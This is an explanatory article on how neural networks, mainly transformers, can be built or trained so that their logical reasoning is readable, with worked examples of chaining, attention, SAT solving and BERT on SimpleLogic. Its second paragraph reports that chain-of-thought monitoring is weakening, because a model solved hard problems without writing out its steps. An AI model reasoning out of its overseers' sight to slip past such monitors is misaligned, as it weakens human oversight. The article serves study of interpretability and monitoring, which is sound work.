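# Neural networks built or trained so that their logical reasoning can be read

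## What it means to read logical reasoning inside a network

A neural network computes by passing lists of numbers (vectors) through layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, until the outputs are right, but it doesn't require the intermediate vectors to make sense to a person. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the procedure a network carries out from its weights and vectors. Logic problems suit this work because people can write down the derivation behind each answer in advance, so a researcher knows which facts, rules and intermediate conclusions to search for. Some researchers also choose the network's task or architecture to make this search easier.

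Many language models also write out their reasoning as text before they answer (a chain of thought), and developers often have a second model review that text along with the actions an AI agent takes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties this oversight depends on are weakening. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps, while the models tested before it could do this for problems that would take the student about 6 minutes.

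### Facts, rules and derivations

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "it rained". A definite clause is a rule with exactly one conclusion and a conjunction of premises, such as "p if q and r". It contains no negation, and its conclusion is never a choice between alternatives, so "p or s if q" does not qualify. A fact is the limiting case, a conclusion with no premises. Take two facts about a winter day, "rain" and "cold", together with five rules:

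1. wet if rain
2. ice if wet and cold
3. slippery if ice
4. slippery if oil
5. heating if cold

The query is whether "slippery" follows.

Forward chaining starts from the facts and applies every rule whose premises all hold. In the first round, rule 1 yields "wet" and rule 5 yields "heating". In the second round, rule 2 yields "ice" from "wet" and "cold". In the third round, rule 3 yields "slippery" and the procedure stops. Rule 4 never applies, because nothing establishes "oil". Without the fact "cold", the procedure would derive only "wet" and halt with the answer no, under the usual convention that a proposition with no derivation counts as false.

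Backward chaining starts from the goal, "slippery", which rules 3 and 4 both conclude. Rule 4 replaces the goal with "oil", which is neither a fact nor the conclusion of any rule, so that branch fails. Rule 3 replaces the goal with "ice", and rule 2 replaces "ice" with "wet" and "cold". "Cold" is a fact. Rule 1 replaces "wet" with "rain", which is also a fact, so the proof is complete.

Both procedures arrive at the same derivation, in which rain gives wet, wet and cold give ice, and ice gives slippery. They differ in their wasted work. Forward chaining derives "heating", which is irrelevant to the query, and backward chaining takes up "oil" as a subgoal. A trace of "heating" in a network's vectors would therefore suggest forward chaining, while a trace of "oil" as a subgoal would suggest backward chaining. A network may also follow neither procedure if some surface regularity, such as the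 number of rules, happens to predict the answer. The derivation also takes three rounds that must happen in sequence, which matters for a network with a fixed number of layers.

### One vector passing through a transformer layer

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. The vector at each token's position then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) writes the update as xₗ = xₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ, where xₗ₋₁ and xₗ are the vectors before and after layer l, aₗ is the output of attention, and mₗ is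 the output of a feed-forward layer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each position multiplies its vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the output is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of a query or key. The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, and a large dot product means a good match. Division by √d keeps these scores from growing with the length of the vectors. The softmax function turns the scores for each query into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. In language models a mask removes later positions from the calculation, so a token draws only on itself and what came before. Several attention heads, each with its own matrices, work side by side in a layer.

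The feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms the vector x at each position separately into max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂. Each entry of max(0, xW₁ + b₁) is a neuron, a weighted sum of the incoming numbers with negative results set to zero. The base model of Vaswani and colleagues had vectors of 512 numbers, eight heads in each attention layer and 2,048 neurons in each feed-forward layer.

In a small example of a layer, each position holds a vector of three numbers, which stand for "wet", "cold" and "ice". The last position holds (0, 1, 0), meaning that only "cold" is established there. An earlier position holds (1, 0, 0), and a filler token between them holds (0, 0, 0). The layer has one head with d = 4, and the query from the last position has a dot product of 8 with the key of the "wet" position and 0 with the other two keys. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 4, 0 and 0, which the softmax turns into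 weights of about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. The value matrix copies the "wet" number and drops the rest, so the head adds (0.96, 0, 0) to the last position, and the residual stream there becomes (0.96, 1, 0).

The feed-forward layer has a single neuron, which computes max(0, wet + cold − 1) = 0.96 and writes the result into the third place. The vector leaves the layer as (0.96, 1, 0.96). The layer has applied rule 2. Without "wet" the neuron would have computed max(0, 0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and "ice" would have stayed at zero. The missing 0.04 comes from the softmax, which gives every position some weight; hard attention, which selects only the best match, would have produced exactly 1. (Real transformers also rescale vectors between these steps.)

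After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the resulting vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Why trained networks are hard to read

The toy layer is readable because each number stands for one proposition. Training rarely produces such a one-to-one match. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and the connections between them are even harder to interpret. As Olah and colleagues point out, if a neuron with five meanings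 feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 relations that nobody can consider individually.

One likely cause is superposition. Interpretability researchers call a property that a network represents a "feature", and they usually find that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of vectors, which may involve many neurons. In superposition, a network has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three directions spread evenly around a plane. A mixed colour is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the amount of that colour. A dark red with amounts (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3) both land on the point (1/3, 0), so they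 can't be told apart from the vector alone. The ambiguity disappears if no mixture contains more than two of the three colours.

Superposition is worthwhile for a network when few features are present at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it represented four features as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular. The drawback of superposition is interference, where one active feature looks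 like slight activity in others.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that when a vector with d dimensions represents n features, a simple readout can recover which features are active, with high probability, as long as the active ones are a random set numbering up to the order of d/log n. For evenly spread directions, recovery is guaranteed for every possible set only up to the order of √d active features. A network that forward-chains and stores all its derived facts in one vector has more features active as the derivation grows. This brings it closer to these limits, which may not happen with ordinary text.

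### Tools for reading vectors and components

The logit lens is the tool that needs the least computation. It applies the final unembedding matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer, which gives the prediction the network would make if the remaining layers added nothing. On the winter-day puzzle, a lens that ranked "ice" first after one layer and "slippery" first after the next would suggest a derivation in progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020. Belrose and colleagues refined it in 2023 with the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before the unembedding. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes both. The logit lens shows only what aligns with the output vocabulary, so it can miss intermediate facts that never appear in the network's answers.

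A linear probe has no such restriction, but it needs labels. The researcher runs the network on thousands of puzzles, records the vector at a chosen position and layer, and labels each vector with the property of interest, such as whether "ice" is derivable. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from a weighted sum of the vector's entries. Its accuracy on new puzzles measures how well the vector encodes the property. Researchers keep the classifier simple because a powerful one might solve the puzzle itself.

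Activation patching changes a network's internal vectors as it runs to see how the answer changes. Suppose a second version of the winter-day puzzle replaces the fact "rain" with "fog", which changes the right answer from yes to no. The researcher runs the network on the first version and stores its internal vectors, then runs it on the second version and overwrites one vector with the stored one. The researcher measures the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If overwriting the output of a particular head moves that difference most of the way back towards "yes", the head carries information the answer depends on. *MicroLens* (2026), a viewer for the residual stream, combines this kind of editing with lens readings, so a user can change a vector and see whether what the lens read affects the network's output.

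Patching many components one at a time can reveal a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour. One much-studied circuit is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, the model must supply "Mary". *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how researchers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. Automated methods now find circuits by patching each connection in turn and deleting those that hardly change the result. The circuit they find can depend on the sentence used for comparison. In a task where the model must complete a date range with a later year, the circuit changed substantially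 depending on whether the comparison sentence used a year ending in 01 or 00.

The best-known component to come out of such work is the induction head, which completes a repeated pair. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. A head in an early layer has already copied information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came before it. At the second "Aunt", the induction head in a later layer produces a query that matches this record, attends to "Sally", and copies it as the prediction. The operation needs two layers because the induction head uses information that the earlier head wrote. It is also close to a step of logic. If a puzzle lists one-premise rules as pairs, premise first, the same lookup takes "rain", finds the pair that begins with it, and returns "wet".

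### Decodable, used, or fully explained

Suppose a probe reads "ice" off a layer's vectors with near-perfect accuracy. This shows only that the information can be decoded from them. Later layers may not use it, and the probe may even be detecting something correlated with "ice" in the training puzzles, such as a large number of rules. A lens reading has the same weakness, and so does a picture of attention weights, which shows where information may flow from but not what that information is.

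Patching can show that a network uses a vector or component. It gives weaker evidence about what the component represents, because overwriting a vector changes everything stored in it. A negative result can also mislead. Sawant and Krejčí describe experiments in which many induction heads formed in parallel, and removing the strongest barely reduced accuracy because weaker ones took its place. An experimenter who tested only that head could have wrongly concluded that it did nothing.

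A complete account also gives every relevant part a role, in enough detail to predict what interventions will do. Causal scrubbing tests such an account. If the hypothesis is that a head's output represents only whether "ice" is true, then its output on one puzzle should be interchangeable with its output on any other puzzle where "ice" has the same truth value. The researcher makes these swaps and computes (L_scrubbed − L_random)/(L_model − L_random), where L_scrubbed, L_random and L_model are the losses, or prediction errors, of the altered network, uniform guessing and the original network. A score near 1 means that the swaps barely raised the loss, and a score near 0 means that they left the network no better than guessing. Brinkmann and colleagues treat causal scrubbing as stronger evidence about a component's role than patching alone.

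Another test is to rebuild the mechanism. Olah and colleagues studied neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, wrote down how they thought the detection worked, and set all the weights of a replacement by hand from that description. The replacement closely mimicked the original. But they did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original, and they could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also triggers the neurons. How complete an account must be is partly a matter of convention, though later work on a network that solves 2-SAT problems proposed formal criteria.

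### Three design choices

Designers who set a network's weights by hand have a full account of how it works before it runs, whereas the account usually comes after training. A working example proves that the architecture can express a derivation, but it doesn't show whether training would ever find those weights.

Training a transformer on a narrow logic task keeps the ordinary learning process but removes most of what a language model has to represent. Because a generator produces the puzzles, the researcher can label every intermediate fact and construct any matched pairs needed for patching. The findings may not transfer to real language models, however. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would generalise from their own toy networks to real ones, and the same caution applies to a transformer trained only on logic puzzles.

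The remaining choice is to restrict the architecture so that training cannot produce certain unreadable solutions, for example by forcing most weights to zero or allowing only hard attention. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time on one version of this and gave it up. They had expected a network without superposition to be readable but to perform somewhat worse. They eliminated superposition by limiting how many neurons could be active, in the extreme to one at a time, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

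Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to explain why training can favor neurons with more than one meaning. Take a single on-off neuron and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token with certainty when A is present, but otherwise must split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. They concluded that changes to the architecture could not produce a language model whose neurons all have a single meaning.

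However, the calculation depends on neurons being scarce. With four neurons instead of one, the same model could give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero. The argument is strong for language models because they have many more useful features than neurons, but a network for a puzzle with a few dozen propositions can have enough neurons for all of them.

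## Attention weights set by hand to carry out derivations

Phan and Yamamoto (2024), in *Implementing Derivations of Definite Logic Programs with Self-Attention Networks*, designed a network on paper, without training. They gave each proposition its own number and chose the weights so that each layer performs one step of backward chaining. A reader can therefore follow the proof by looking at the vectors passed between layers.

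### Goals, heads and bodies

A definite program is a finite set of definite clauses, each with a conclusion, called its head, and premises, called its body. Backward chaining matches a goal to a head and returns the body, much as attention matches a query to keys and returns values. Phan and Yamamoto implement backward chaining as attention, with the current goals in the query vector, the clause heads in the keys, and the clause bodies in the values.

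Their example program has seven propositional symbols and one clause for each:

1. p if q and r
2. q if s
3. r if s and t
4. s if u
5. t if ⊤
6. u if ⊤
7. w if ⊥

The symbol ⊤ stands for "true" and ⊥ for "false", so t and u are facts and nothing can prove w. The program needs an explicit clause for w because, without it, a lone goal w would match no key, all the scores would tie at zero, and the attention would spread over the whole program.

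Every vector has nine entries, in the order p, q, r, s, t, u, w, ⊤, ⊥. Clause 1 has the key (1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) and the value (0,1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0). For ⊤ and ⊥, the key and value both represent that symbol, so either one stays among the goals once it appears. Because every symbol heads exactly one clause, the stacked keys form the identity matrix.

With the keys and values stacked into matrices K and V, a layer turns the goals q into

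H(hardmax(qKᵀ)V)

Hardmax replaces softmax, dividing the attention weight equally among the positions with the highest score and giving the rest zero. A step function, H, replaces the usual feed-forward layer and sets positive entries to 1 and all others to 0. The result replaces the old goals, whereas a standard transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that this layer performs exactly one step of backward chaining if no two clauses share a head. The score for a clause is 1 if its head is among the goals and 0 otherwise, so hardmax selects the clauses for the current goals and no others. The weighted sum of their bodies is positive at a symbol only if it occurs in at least one of them. H then turns the positive entries into ones.

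### From the query down to the facts

The query p takes four layers:

| Layer | Goals going in | Output of attention | Goals coming out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {p} | (0,1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0) | {q, r} |
| 2 | {q, r} | (0,0,0,1,½,0,0,0,0) | {s, t} |
| 3 | {s, t} | (0,0,0,0,0,½,0,½,0) | {u, ⊤} |
| 4 | {u, ⊤} | (0,0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0) | {⊤} |

In the second layer, hardmax gives weight ½ to the clause for q and ½ to the clause for r. Both clauses have s in their bodies, so s receives ½ + ½ = 1. Only the clause for r has t in its body, so t receives ½. The step function raises t to 1, so the vector that enters the third layer is (0,0,0,1,1,0,0,0,0). Without this correction, s would score higher than t in the third layer, hardmax would select only the clause for s, and the network would drop the goal t.

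The third layer replaces t with ⊤, which remains while the fourth layer processes u. A vector with ⊤ as its only goal means the proof has succeeded. If the query had been w, the first layer would have returned ⊥, which means failure. The proof of p uses six clauses but takes only four layers, because each layer replaces all the current goals at once.

The network must divide attention equally among tied matches. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, distinguish average hard attention, which takes the mean over all the best matches, from unique hard attention, which takes only the leftmost one. Phan and Yamamoto use average hard attention. With unique hard attention, the second layer would select only the clause for q, so the network could "prove" p without checking r.

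### From the facts up to the query

Phan and Yamamoto also adapt attention to forward chaining, using a method from *Computing Logic Programming Semantics in Linear Algebra* (Nguyen, Sakama and colleagues, 2018). They trace this line of research to a 2017 paper by Sakama, Inoue and Sato, which encoded logic programs as matrices and higher-order arrays and computed their consequences by multiplication.

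A vector now lists which propositions are true, and ⊤ and ⊥ drop out. The program becomes a matrix with one row for each head. If a clause has M premises, its row has 1/M in the column of each premise. A fact has a 1 in its own column, which keeps it true from one round to the next. For the seven-symbol program this definition gives:

| Head | p | q | r | s | t | u | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
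| p | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying a row by the truth vector gives the share of that clause's premises that are true. The computation starts with the facts t and u, written as (0,0,0,0,1,1,0), and the first multiplication gives (0,0,½,1,1,1,0). A threshold then sets entries of at least 1 to 1 and all others to 0, which leaves s, t and u. The second round gives (0,1,1,1,1,1,0), which adds q and r. The third gives (1,1,1,1,1,1,0), which adds p. A fourth round changes nothing, so the procedure stops with everything true except w.

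In attention terms, the bodies are now the keys and the heads are the values. Phan and Yamamoto also drop the normalisation of the scores, because the fractions 1/M already normalise them. They specify only the attention half of this layer. The threshold appears in the matrix method, which *Partial Evaluation of Logic Programs in Vector Spaces* (Sakama, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) sets out in detail.

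The threshold has to be at 1. In the first round r has the value ½, because t is true and s is not yet. The step function from the backward-chaining network would turn this into 1, so the network would derive r from t alone. In this program the mistake is harmless, because s becomes true in the same round and r would follow a round later anyway. But if u were not a fact, only t would be true, and a network with that step function would still derive r in the first round and p, from r alone, in the second.

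An ordinary feed-forward layer can compute this threshold exactly. No clause in the program has more than two premises, so the only possible values are 0, ½ and 1. A neuron that computes max(0, 2x − 1) maps these to 0, 0 and 1. This neuron does the same job as the one that combined "wet" and "cold" in the winter-day example.

### Two clauses for one conclusion

The condition that no two clauses share a head excludes many ordinary problems. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), for instance, studies problems in which several rules can share a conclusion and any one of them is enough to prove it.

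Suppose a program contains "p if q" and "p if r". The goal p matches both keys, so hardmax gives each clause weight ½. The weighted sum of the bodies has ½ at q and ½ at r, and the step function turns both into ones. The new goals are q and r together, although either would have been enough. Likewise, in the winter-day puzzle, "slippery" can follow from "ice" or from "oil", but the layer would return both as goals. Since nothing establishes "oil", the query would fail even though it has a valid proof.

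For forward chaining, Sakama and colleagues solve the problem by giving each clause its own new symbol and adding an "or" rule that joins these symbols. The row for an "or" rule has a 1 instead of a fraction for each alternative, so one true alternative is enough to reach the threshold.

Nguyen Quoc, Inoue and Sakama (2020), in *Enhancing Linear Algebraic Computation of Logic Programs Using Sparse Representation*, give an example with the clauses "p if q and r", "p if s and t", "r if s" and "q if t" and the facts s and t. They rewrite the first two clauses as "u if q and r", "v if s and t" and "p if u or v". In the first round, s and t yield q, r and v. In the second, v yields p, while q and r yield u. In the third, p receives 1 from both u and v, and the threshold reduces the total of 2 to 1. The rewriting adds two symbols, and deriving p from s and t takes one more round than it would directly.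 The matrix is mostly empty, with 10 nonzero entries out of 49, and the matrices of larger programs are even emptier because rules rarely contain more than a few of the available symbols.

This repair doesn't work for backward chaining. The goal vector lists propositions that must all hold, so it cannot record that either of two would be enough. A network could keep a separate vector for each alternative, but the number of vectors could then multiply at every step. Phan and Yamamoto conjecture that several attention heads could handle some extensions of definite programs, but they do not construct an example.

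Even the matrix method has to search explicitly when a program contains negation. Nguyen Quoc and colleagues treat "not t" as a new symbol and guess its truth value in advance. They give each combination of guesses its own column in a matrix, process all the columns together, and keep those whose guesses are consistent with what the program derives. Ten negated symbols require up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 columns.

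### Cycles and the number of layers

The two directions also differ on cyclic programs. Sakama and colleagues work through the clauses "p if q", "q if p and r" and "r if s", with the fact s. Here p and q depend on each other. Forward chaining starts with s and derives r. In the next round q reaches only ½, because r is true but p is not, so the threshold sets it to 0. The procedure then stops without deriving p, which is correct because p does not follow from the program.

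The backward-chaining network never reaches that answer. Starting from p, its goals are {q}, {p, r}, {q, s}, {p, r, ⊤}, {q, s, ⊤}, {p, r, ⊤} and so on, alternating endlessly between the last two sets. It never produces ⊥ or a set containing only ⊤. The network can't detect the repetition because it has no component that compares the current goals with earlier ones.

Even without cycles, the number of layers limits the length of a proof. Given the query p, a three-layer network would stop at {u, ⊤} without answering it. An acyclic program with N symbols needs at most N layers, and a chain in which each symbol depends on the next needs all N.

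Sakama and colleagues shorten the computation by multiplying the program matrix by itself, which merges successive rules into one. They call this partial evaluation. On Phan and Yamamoto's program, the row for p in the squared matrix has ¾ at s and ¼ at t, so a single multiplication takes s and t directly to p. Squaring that matrix gives p a row with ¾ at u and ¼ at t, and one multiplication then derives p straight from the facts. The answer is still correct, but q, r and s no longer appear as intermediate steps. A network built this way would need less depth, and less of the derivation could be read from its vectors.

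### What follows for language models

Phan and Yamamoto believe their results show that large language models (LLMs) "implicitly have the power of logical inference". Their construction shows that attention is a natural way to select clauses and replace goals, but this is not enough to establish their conclusion about LLMs.

Phan and Yamamoto's construction stores the program's rules in the key and value matrices, so a new program needs new matrices. A language model reads the rules as text and has to compute suitable keys and values from the tokens, using the same weights for every prompt. The construction does not include this step.

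The replacement of softmax is another. With ordinary softmax and the same scores, the query p would give weight 0.25 to its own clause and 0.09 to each of the other eight entries. Every symbol in any body, including ⊥, would then have a positive value, so the step function would turn them all into goals and the network would report failure after one layer. Larger scores and a higher cutoff in the step function would fix this example. Multiplying the scores by 10 would push the unwanted values below 0.001, while genuine goals would stay near 1/9 or above. But the proof includes no such fix. Lin and Barcelo note that researchers still do not know how well the theory of hard attention approximates softmax transformers in general.

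Training may also fail to find weights that exist. Lin and Barcelo illustrate this with parity, the task of deciding whether a letter occurs an even number of times in a text. A softmax transformer can express the solution, but training one to high accuracy appears to be extremely difficult. Majority, the task of deciding which of two letters occurs more often, is much easier to learn. The suspected reason is that changing any single letter always changes the parity but rarely changes the majority. A logical derivation can also depend on a single fact, so a transformer's ability to express the derivation is weak evidence that a trained model has learned it.

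Dávila Quintero (2025) objects that the construction requires a neural system different from existing language models and may reduce efficiency. *Modeling Next-Token Prediction as Left-Nested Intuitionistic Implication* (2026) sketches a similar interpretation of attention, in which keys index clauses and values represent derived facts, but describes a logic-based explanation of transformer inference as an open challenge.

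### A SAT solver compiled into a transformer

*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) closed some of these gaps with a construction for a harder problem. Its transformer reads the problem as tokens, so one set of weights handles every problem up to a chosen size. It also writes out its steps as a chain of thought. Each new token triggers another pass through the layers, so the number of layers no longer limits the length of the reasoning.

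The problem is 3-SAT. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause joins up to three literals with "or", and a formula is a list of clauses. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The rule "p if q and r" can be written as the clause "p or not q or not r". But 3-SAT also allows clauses with more than one possible conclusion, and these can force a solver to guess.

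The transformer assumes a value for a variable, deduces what follows, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction. It represents each clause as a vector with one entry for each possible literal, and the current assignment as a similar vector that marks the literals not yet made false. The dot product of the two vectors counts the literals in the clause that could still be true. If the count is 0, the transformer has reached a contradiction. If it is 1, the remaining literal must be true, a deduction that SAT researchers call unit propagation.

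One of their example formulas has six clauses, with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or":

1. ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄
2. ¬x₁ ∨ x₃ ∨ x₄
3. ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₃
4. x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ ¬x₄
5. x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬x₄
6. x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₄

Suppose the solver first assumes that x₂ and x₁ are true. Clause 1 forces x₄ to be false, and clause 2 then forces x₃ to be true. Clause 3 now has a count of 0, so the solver backtracks and makes x₁ false. Clause 4 forces x₄ to be false again, which contradicts clause 6, so the solver has to make x₂ false as well. It can then assume that x₃ and x₄ are true, clause 5 forces x₁ to be true, and all six clauses hold.

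A single attention head can test whether the assignment satisfies the whole formula. The score for each clause is minus the number of its literals that the assignment makes true, and an extra position has a fixed score of −0.5. If every clause has at least one true literal, all the clause scores are −1 or lower, so the head attends most to the extra position, whose value is 1, for "satisfied". If some clause has no true literal, that clause scores 0, so the head attends most to it instead, and its value is 0. The head compares all the clauses at once, so the bound on the number of written steps does not depend on the number of clauses.

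The full network has seven layers with up to five attention heads each. The first four layers locate the boundaries between clauses and add up token vectors into clause and assignment vectors. The fifth runs the logical tests, and the last two combine the results. The output layer ranks the possible next tokens in a fixed order of priority by giving higher-priority tokens larger logits.

Pan and colleagues wrote this design as a short program in a restricted form of NumPy, a Python library for arrays. They used their own tool, PARAT, to convert the program into the weights of a PyTorch model. Tracr, an earlier compiler, similarly turns programs into transformers. They compiled a version for formulas with up to 20 variables and 88 clauses and tested it on 51 sets of 2,000 random formulas. Some sets consisted of pairs that differed in a single literal, where one formula was satisfiable and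 the other was not. Surface statistics would barely help a solver distinguish the two formulas in such a pair. The compiled model answered every formula correctly.

The proof guarantees that the model answers a formula with p variables after writing at most p·2^(p+1) tokens, or about 42 million for 20 variables. On the test formulas it never needed more than 8p·2^(0.08p) tokens, or about 485 for 20 variables, because deduction eliminated most of the guesses. This smaller limit still grows exponentially with p, and the worst case remains possible.

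Softmax attention introduces an error that Pan and colleagues control with a scaling factor, β. A larger β makes the attention closer to hard attention but requires larger weights. On the paired formulas, the model made no mistakes at any size when β was 17.5 or higher. At lower values it made mistakes, more of them on formulas with more variables. The arithmetic of softmax explains why. If the best score leads 88 others by 0.5, it receives only about 2% of the weight. Multiplying all the scores by 17.5 raises its share to about 99%, but more clauses would dilute it again, so fixed weights stop working once the formulas are large enough.

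Pan and colleagues also trained ordinary transformers, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, on written solutions in the same style. Models trained on formulas with 6 to 10 or 11 to 15 variables gave the right answer more than 99% of the time on new formulas in the same size range, including formulas from unseen distributions. The share of solutions in which every step was valid ranged from 86% to 99%. It is unclear from these scores whether the trained models use anything like the hand-set mechanism. Their accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than the training set contained, while the compiled model answered every formula correctly up to the 20 variables it was built for.

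## A logic task that BERT can represent but did not learn

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) had also found it hard to tell what a trained transformer had learned, a few years before Pan and colleagues and with simpler rules. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, they trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, to judge whether a statement follows from a short list of facts and rules in English. It answered 99% of new questions correctly, and a version trained on derivations of up to three steps scored 97.6% on derivations of five steps. They then deleted sentences essential to the proof of a true statement. A theorem prover would change its answer to "false" every time, but the model did so only 81% of the time. They left open whether the model was reasoning at all.

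Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, studied this with a simpler task, SimpleLogic. They worked out by hand weights that let BERT, another pretrained language model, solve the task perfectly. They also trained BERT on the task to see whether it would learn to solve it perfectly.

A SimpleLogic problem consists of facts, rules, and a query. The rules are definite clauses with one to three premises. Each problem has 5 to 30 propositions, at least one fact, and at most four times as many rules as propositions. The propositions are adjectives from a fixed list of 150, such as "happy" and "complicated", but their meanings don't affect the answer. Problems range in depth from 0 to 6. For a provable query, the depth is that of the shallowest proof, so the winter-day query has a depth of 3. For an unprovable query, it is how far a backward search must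 go before every attempted proof fails.

### Forward chaining inside BERT

The hand-built network has BERT's standard 12 layers, with 768 numbers in the vector at each position. Its first layer parses the text and gathers each rule into the vector at the separator that follows it. That vector holds the rule's three premises and its conclusion in four slots of 64 numbers. In each slot, 63 numbers form a signature that identifies the proposition, and the last number is its current truth value. Rules with fewer than three premises get extra premises that are always true, and a fact becomes a rule with three always-true premises. The query Q becomes the rule "Q if Q" at the first position, where BERT gives its answer.

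Every later layer carries out one round of forward chaining. Three attention heads look up the three premises, each by comparing its premise with the conclusions of all the rules. Before the usual scaling, the score is

β(s · s′ + v′/4)

where s is the signature of the premise, s′ and v′ are the signature and truth value of a conclusion, and β is a large constant. Signatures have length 1, and any two different ones have a dot product below 0.5. A matching conclusion that is already true therefore scores 1.25β, a matching conclusion that is not yet true scores β, and any other proposition scores less than 0.75β. A large β makes the softmax put almost all the weight on the best score, and the head copies that conclusion's truth value.

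The v′/4 term handles cases where two rules share a conclusion, which Phan and Yamamoto's backward-chaining layer could not. For example, "slippery" might follow from either "ice" or "oil". Once "ice" has made one copy of "slippery" true, that copy scores higher than the other, so one successful rule is enough. The first layer also adds a rule "p if false" for every premise p, so that a proposition still has a match when it is not the conclusion of any other rule.

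The feed-forward layer then checks whether all three premises hold. With a, b and c as the truth values that the heads found, it computes the conclusion's new truth value as

10[max(0, a + b + c − 2.3) − max(0, a + b + c − 2.4)]

Because softmax attention is slightly inexact, a true premise can have a value from 0.8 to 1, and a false one from 0 to 0.2. Three true premises add up to at least 2.4, and the output is exactly 1. If one is false, the sum is at most 2.2, and the output is exactly 0. This rounding keeps errors from building up over the layers.

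Zhang and colleagues proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every SimpleLogic problem that needs up to n − 2 steps. Their 12-layer implementation solved every problem up to depth 10 and used only a small share of BERT's parameters. It reads the rules from the text, so it doesn't need new weights for each new program, as Phan and Yamamoto's network does. Apart from the parsing layer, all its layers have identical weights.

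### What BERT learned from examples

Zhang and colleagues could not train BERT on a uniform sample of all possible problems, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 propositions and 120 rules. They wrote two generators instead. Rule-Priority (RP) draws random facts and rules, then computes the answer by forward chaining. Label-Priority (LP) randomly assigns true or false to each proposition, then draws facts and rules that agree with the assignment. Both can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but with different probabilities. They sampled 560,000 problems from each generator, with 80,000 at every depth.

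They also trained a network on both kinds of data and tested it on LP*, a variant of LP in which queries tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP | RP | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| RP | LP | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| LP | LP | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| LP | RP | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
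| RP and LP | RP and LP | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| RP and LP | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

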